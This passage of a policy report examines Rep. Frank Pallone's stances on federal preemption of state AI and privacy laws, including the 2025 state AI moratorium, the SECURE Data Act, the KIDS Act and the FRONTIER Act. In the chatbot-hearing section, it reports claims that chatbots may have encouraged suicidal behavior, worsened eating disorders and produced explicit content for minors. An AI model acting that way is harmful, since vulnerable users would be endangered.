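His defense is that the ADPPA would have given Californians federal protections in return, while the moratorium offered them nothing new. Thierer's point about general laws does not remove this difference, because both proposals would have left state civil rights and consumer protection laws in force.

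Zweifel-Keegan drew much the same distinction in legal terms. He wrote that preemption requires the federal government to commit to its own policies in the area it takes over, and that a moratorium looked like a fallback for a Congress without such policies.

The defense answers the charge of inconsistency, but Pallone's opposition to the moratorium shows little about how weak a federal AI law he might accept. In 2024 he had sponsored APRA even without its civil rights section. The moratorium had no federal protections, so it would have fallen short of even a very low standard.

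### Defeat in the Senate

The House passed the budget bill by 215 votes to 214 on 22 May, with the ban still in it. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, had tried and failed to remove the ban in the Rules Committee. Taxes and spending received far more attention than the ban, so the vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI.

Senate Republicans then rewrote the ban to fit the budget rules. Their text of 5 June required states to comply with the ban to receive money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, revised the wording after the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposed the ban, argued that the new version still put the whole $42.5 billion program at stake, rather than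 just the $500 million the bill would add to it.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, held a position close to Pallone's on what Congress should do first. Her state had passed a law protecting musicians' voices from AI imitation. Until Congress passed a preemptive federal law, she said in May, "we can't call for a moratorium on these things." She later cosponsored a compromise that would have cut the ban to five years, then opposed it.

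With the compromise gone, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to strike section 43201(c). In *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, Hung (2026) called this "a clear rejection" of the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because senators who had supported the moratorium also voted to remove it once it was failing. President Trump signed the budget law without it on 4 July (McDermott Will & Emery, *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*).

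Pallone had argued against the ban early, but he lacked the votes to stop it in the House. Republican opposition was decisive in the Senate. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the ban, and a bipartisan group of attorneys general from 40 states and territories had urged Congress to drop it.

### The attempts to revive it

In November 2025, White House AI adviser David Sacks and House Majority Leader Steve Scalise led a push to add a provision preempting some state AI laws to the annual defense bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Seeks to Halt State AI Rules Vilified by Tech Industry* (2025). Congress passes a defense bill every year, so opponents of one provision are under pressure to accept it so the rest can pass.

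Pallone objected at a hearing on chatbots on 18 November. In his prepared statement, he said he saw no reason to stop states from regulating AI's harms when Congress "has not yet passed a similar law." He also said that in Congress, "we often look at what states do to decide what we should do," as Miller reported in *US Democrats criticize attempts to block state AI laws* (2025). But he was wrong to claim that Republicans had sought a ten-year ban on states regulating AI "in any way," because the proposal made exceptions for general laws and criminal penalties.

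On 2 December Scalise said the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the provision, though he was still looking for another place for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). At a hearing on children's online safety the same day, Pallone urged Congress to "let states continue to respond to rapidly evolving technologies," including chatbots. His argument was similar to one California's governor had made to him against the ADPPA in 2022. However, Pallone was discussing child safety and had not ruled out preemption in a general privacy law.

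The administration was meanwhile preparing an executive order. On 25 November, amid reports that the order would threaten states' broadband money, Pallone, Matsui and Yvette Clarke of New York wrote to the agency that runs BEAD. The press release *E&C Democrats Demand Trump Administration Follow the Law and Implement BEAD Program* quoted their reminder that an executive order "cannot override existing laws passed by Congress" (House Energy and Commerce Democrats, 2025). Most of the letter concerned the agency's handling of BEAD more broadly. The next day Matsui and dozens of other House Democrats, not including Pallone, sent congressional leaders a letter opposing both the defense bill proposal and the planned order (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025).

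Trump signed the order in December. It set up a task force to sue over state AI laws, told federal agencies to review laws that restrict AI's growth, and authorized them to withhold funds from states that did not comply, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration would have to persuade courts to strike the laws down or use federal money to pressure states into dropping them. Pallone and his colleagues wrote to the broadband agency again in March 2026, after getting no answer to their first letter. House Energy and Commerce Democrats called the order "illegal" when they announced the second letter.

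## The consumer protections Pallone wants for AI and personal data

Pallone opposed the state AI moratorium because Congress had no national rules ready to replace the state laws. His own proposals for AI are still general, but he is far more specific about personal data. He treats strong privacy rules as a large part of regulating AI.

### The harms he sees in chatbots

At the chatbot hearing on 18 November 2025, Pallone acknowledged that chatbots had "obvious benefits." They find information as a search engine does, but they can also summarize it and refine their answers in response to follow-up questions. He said Americans were using them to get more done at work and plan their exercise.

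He then discussed users who had killed themselves shortly after long conversations with chatbots. He said published transcripts showed that the chatbots "may have enabled or even encouraged suicidal behavior." He also cited reports of chatbots making eating disorders worse and producing sexually explicit content for minors. He argued that a product with so many users does great damage even if tragic outcomes are rare, but he did not claim that chatbots had caused the deaths.

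His other concern was privacy. Companies save people's conversations with chatbots and may use them to train AI or share them with undisclosed third parties, though many people believe these conversations are private. Pallone thought this especially worrying when people ask for medical or mental health advice.

Pallone wanted high-quality research and "greater oversight" so that Congress could develop guardrails, and he complained that secretive companies had made the research difficult. He wanted states to be free to protect their residents until Congress acted. He proposed no specific federal rule for chatbots, such as an age limit, a safety test before release or liability for harmful advice, so his statement gives little idea of what federal chatbot law he would accept in place of the states' laws.

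### What he wants from a privacy law

Pallone was much more definite on 3 June 2026, when a subcommittee held a hearing on the SECURE Data Act. House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone on Republicans' SECURE Data Act* (2026) gives his list of what Americans need from a national privacy law:

- companies that collect and use data responsibly;
- use of sensitive data only for limited purposes that the person controls;
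- an easy way to opt out of data sales and invasive targeted ads across all data brokers and websites, rather than one by one;
- protection against data breaches and misuse, with legal remedies when it fails;
- protection against discriminatory uses of data;
- the strongest possible protections for children and teenagers.

Pallone argued that AI makes these protections more urgent because it gives companies more reason to gather personal data and lets them do more harm with it. He imagined chatbots that tailor recommendations to people's "unconscious wants" and algorithms that set prices from intimate details. At the same hearing, Caitriona Fitzgerald, deputy director of the privacy group EPIC, described grocery stores using personalized pricing to find out the most a shopper will pay for eggs (*Testimony of Caitriona Fitzgerald*, 2026).

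A privacy law of this kind would address only some of the harms Pallone named in November. It could stop a chatbot company from selling advertisers what a user told it about her depression. It would do little to protect a user whom a chatbot encourages to harm himself, because that danger comes from the chatbot's answers.

### The strongest state as the benchmark

Pallone told the June hearing that federal privacy rules "must exceed the strongest protections of any state" instead of setting a weak ceiling. He said the ADPPA and APRA had recognized this principle.

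Neither bill fully met that test. The ADPPA threatened Californians' right to opt out of profiling. Pallone also said that both bills included "algorithmic accountability measures," but APRA no longer had its section on algorithms when Cathy McMorris Rodgers introduced the bill, with Pallone as a cosponsor.

The test makes more sense as a comparison of whole laws, in which a federal bill may be weaker than a state law on one point if it is stronger overall. Fitzgerald explained EPIC's position in roughly this way, saying that her group disliked the preemption in the ADPPA and APRA but supported both bills because it found their rules "largely stronger than existing state laws." The comparison still requires a judgment about whether the gains outweigh the losses, which Pallone and the Californians disagreed about in 2022.

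The SECURE Data Act falls short on either reading. John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, introduced it on 21 April with eight Republican colleagues and no Democrats (U.S. Congress, *Securing and Establishing Consumer Uniform Rights and Enforcement over Data Act*, 2026). The table compares the bill with some of the stronger state rules, drawing mainly on Pallone's examples and Fitzgerald's testimony.

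| Subject | A stronger state rule | SECURE Data Act |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | Maryland limits companies to what they need to provide the product or service requested | Companies may collect what they need for any purpose they have disclosed |
| Selling sensitive data | Maryland bans it | Allowed with the person's consent |
| Data brokers | California lets residents delete their data from all brokers in one step | A national registry of brokers, but no one-step deletion |
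| Opting out of ads and data sales | Twelve states make companies honor a single browser setting | The Commerce Department has three years to report on whether such a setting is feasible |
| Private lawsuits | Illinois allows them over face scans and other biometric data | None |

Maryland bars the maker of a glucose app from selling a user's readings even if she consents, while the SECURE Data Act would allow the sale with her consent. Fitzgerald pointed out that the bill would let a company ask for that consent in the same document as its other terms, so a user who wanted the app might have to accept the sale too. Unlike the laws of more than a dozen states, the bill does not ban designs that manipulate people into agreeing.

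Maryland took its limits on data collection from language Pallone negotiated in 2022 for the ADPPA, a federal bill that never became law. A bill now before his committee would override those limits.

The bill's sponsors say it also requires data minimization, because companies could collect only what is "adequate, relevant, and reasonably necessary" for the purposes they have disclosed. Pallone called this notice and consent "by a different name," and the rule would work as he describes. Connecticut has a similar rule, which its attorney general has called an "exploitable standard."

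Only the FTC and state attorneys general could enforce the bill, and they would first have to give a company written notice and 45 days to fix the problem. Fitzgerald cited Texas's lawsuit against the insurer Allstate, which the state accuses of secretly collecting and selling drivers' locations. She said a company that stopped within the 45 days would escape any penalty under the bill for what it had already done. The ADPPA gave companies 45 days only when a private plaintiff sought a court order.

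### How far "relates to" would reach

The ADPPA would have overridden state laws "covered by" its provisions. The SECURE Data Act would override any state law that "relates to" its provisions, which is a much broader test.

Suppose a state bans stores from using shoppers' personal data to set prices. Under the "covered by" wording, a court would ask whether the federal law dealt with the same subject in substance. If the federal law had no rule on pricing, the state would have a good chance of keeping its ban. Under "relates to," a store could argue that the ban restricts the use of personal data, which the federal law regulates, and that this connection is enough to preempt the ban.

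The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the broader wording for this reason. In *US Chamber Statement for Record on the SECURE Data Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the Chamber argued that "covered by" would require Congress to write every state's requirements into the federal law to displace them all. States could also pass new laws on subjects Congress had not thought of, which would bring back the patchwork of state laws.

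Pallone objected that states would be "forever barred" from dealing with new privacy harms from technologies like AI. Congress could amend the law, but it so rarely returns to privacy statutes that his worry is reasonable. He also said the bill would invalidate state laws on wiretapping, robocalls, data breach notification, civil rights and children's online safety. Lawyers have been more cautious. Zweifel-Keegan and Botero (2026), in *SECURE Data Act*, expected the bill's preemption clause to override state privacy laws and data broker registries but only "possibly" some sector-specific laws. The law firm Paul, Weiss thought it might displace many state-law claims over data breaches. Courts would have to decide how far the clause reaches.

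The Chamber would welcome the end of some of the laws on Pallone's list. Crenshaw complained that lawyers had used old telephone eavesdropping laws to file more than 4,000 suits over cookies and other ordinary website tools. Industry also wants to end the Illinois biometric law, which the ADPPA would have left in place. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the privacy association IAPP told StateScoop in *House subcommittee splits on SECURE Data Act that preempts state privacy laws* (2026) that companies see little point in a federal standard that leaves such laws in force.

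### The case for the bill

The sponsors mainly argue that the bill follows laws the states have already chosen. Joyce told the hearing that the bill built on more than twenty of them, from "red states, blue states, and purple states." The Chamber counted twenty states with similar laws, which eleven Republican and nine Democratic governors signed and more than 1,100 Democratic state legislators voted for. Pallone dismissed the bill's models as "industry-friendly" laws "pushed by Big Tech," but the Chamber could respond that his own state, New Jersey, is one of the twenty.

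Fitzgerald replied that technology companies had drafted the original model in Washington state in 2019, and that a lobbyist then took it to Virginia, which passed it in 2021. This history weakens the argument from consensus, since legislatures may have copied an industry draft, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad. Her claim that the bill is weaker than the weakest state law goes too far. According to the Chamber, some states give residents no right to opt out of targeted advertising or automated profiling, and the bill would give everyone both rights.

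People in the 28 states without a general privacy law would gain the most from the bill, which would let all Americans see, correct and delete their data, and refuse its sale. Gus Bilirakis, who had negotiated the ADPPA and APRA with Pallone and now chairs the subcommittee, said that whether Americans' data was protected "depends entirely on which state they're in." Pallone's test gives little weight to residents of those 28 states, because it measures a federal bill against what the best-protected Americans already have.

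The Chamber cited an estimate that California's new rules on cybersecurity, risk assessments and automated decisions would cost businesses at least $4.8 billion over ten years. But that figure measures the burden of strict rules in one state, and an equally strict national law would impose that burden everywhere, so the estimate supports weaker rules more than uniform ones.

The Chamber also warned that limits like Maryland's could interfere with fraud checks and identity verification. That is a fair concern about any strict rule, though the ADPPA listed fraud prevention among its permitted purposes to address this.

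Some Republicans shared Pallone's doubts about consent. Kat Cammack of Florida wanted companies to get people's express agreement before sharing their data, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Cliff Bentz of Oregon admitted that he often scrolls through privacy policies and clicks "yes." If Pallone writes a privacy bill in 2027, members like these may be open to part of his argument.

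In late August, LegiScan's *US HB8413* (2026) still listed the SECURE Data Act's April referral to committee as its last action. The bill will expire when this Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first. On the day it was released, Pallone complained that Republicans had written it without Democrats. "We're always willing to work with them on any issue," he said in Bloomberg Government's *Data Privacy Bill to Replace State Laws Floated by House GOP* (2026). He told the June hearing that a compromise like those of 2022 and 2024 was the only way forward.

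### Children's safety and the KIDS Act

The committee had already split over preemption on 5 March 2026, when it voted 28 to 24 to approve the KIDS Act, a Republican package on children's online safety. Every Democrat voted no.

The package included rules for chatbots that children use. Companies would have to disclose that a chatbot is not human and advise children to take a break after three hours of continuous use. Chatbots could not pose as doctors, therapists or other licensed professionals. These rules addressed some of the concerns Pallone had raised in November, but he said the bills would leave children "less safe online than they are today."

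Democrats had two main objections, according to Axios' *House GOP advances kids' online safety package*. They said the preemption language would keep states from passing stronger laws, and they wanted a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps against harm from features such as endless scrolling. The Senate passed a package with such a duty 91 to 3 in 2024.

Pallone accused Republicans of "walking away from the stronger preemption standards" in earlier versions. He must have meant that the earlier wording protected the states better, not that it overrode more state law, because he called the change a "giant gift" to Big Tech.

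Brett Guthrie, the committee's chair, said Republicans had worked hard for a bipartisan bill and that the lack of one "cannot be an excuse for inaction." He had a point about children in states with no chatbot rules, who would have gained some protection at once. Democrats could answer that barring states from setting stronger rules would lock in weak protections just as states were learning what chatbots do to children.

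The SECURE Data Act later led to a similar dispute. Fitzgerald said it could override dozens of state laws protecting minors and might also block lawsuits. She cited a Kentucky school district that had just won a $27 million settlement from Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube over addictive design. Many of the district's claims concerned personalized feeds, so companies facing similar claims could argue that those claims "relate to" the federal privacy law.

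### Two bills on advanced AI

On 4 June 2026, the day after the privacy hearing, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They had disagreed about the ten-year ban a year earlier, and the draft was a compromise. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but only for three years. States could still have regulated how people and companies use AI, including employers' use of screening software.

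Unlike the state AI moratorium, the draft included federal obligations. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. But the draft would also have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data, and replaced AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal versions that state attorneys general could help enforce.

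Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the draft turned the existing floor of state laws into a federal ceiling. A House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not be "the basis for productive dialogue." Ted Lieu of California, one of the commission's leaders, stressed that the commission spoke only for itself, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). He promised to give Hakeem Jeffries a separate AI framework by the end of the year.

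Obernolte and Trahan turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It would require the largest developers to publish safety plans, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents. The sponsors narrowed the preemption after seven weeks of feedback, according to a Trahan press release collected by Capitol Releases, but they did not remove it. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Jay Obernolte's office still promised a "uniform national standard" to prevent a patchwork of state rules. Trahan has since revised the bill to leave stronger state laws in force, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards.

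Pallone does not appear to have taken a public position on the June draft or on either version of the FRONTIER Act, and he was not among the sponsors. He may soon find it hard to avoid taking one, because the bill went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which he hopes to chair.

### The data center moratorium and his plans for 2027

Pallone has gone further on AI data centers than on AI itself. On 24 June 2026, at a markup of energy legislation, he called for a national moratorium on the centers until there was a way to protect the country's air, water and power bills.

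His reasons concerned electricity and pollution. In House Energy and Commerce Democrats' *Pallone Calls for National AI Data Center Moratorium at Energy Subcommittee Markup* (2026), he cited a forecast that data centers could use more than 15 percent of the country's electricity by 2030, and the mid-Atlantic grid operator's estimate that its customers had paid over $9 billion the previous year for the power that data centers needed. Four towns in his district, including Asbury Park and Sayreville, had already sought moratoriums of their own.

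A month later he described the moratorium as a fallback. He told Siegel that if he became chair, he would first pursue pollution rules, siting standards and protections for electricity customers. He called the issue "a top priority" and said a moratorium was a real possibility if Congress could not agree on guardrails.

He would have trouble getting a data center moratorium through his own party. Jeffries said a moratorium was "certainly not a position that I've articulated at this moment," according to Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*. Kathy Castor of Florida, a senior Democrat on the committee, opposed one. She and a Republican were sponsoring a milder bill that would make states consider charging data centers the full cost of the electrical infrastructure they need. The committee approved that bill unanimously in July, and in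 September the House passed a bipartisan bill with the same aim, as Merino (2026) reported in *House passes bill to shield households from data center energy costs*. Guthrie still firmly opposed a pause in November, according to Patteson and Merino (2026), in *Daily on Energy*.

Pallone's guardrails would raise the preemption question again. If Congress set national siting standards, a developer that met them might argue that no town could turn it away. In his June remarks, Pallone praised the towns and urged Congress to follow them, but he did not say whether they could still refuse a project that met federal standards.
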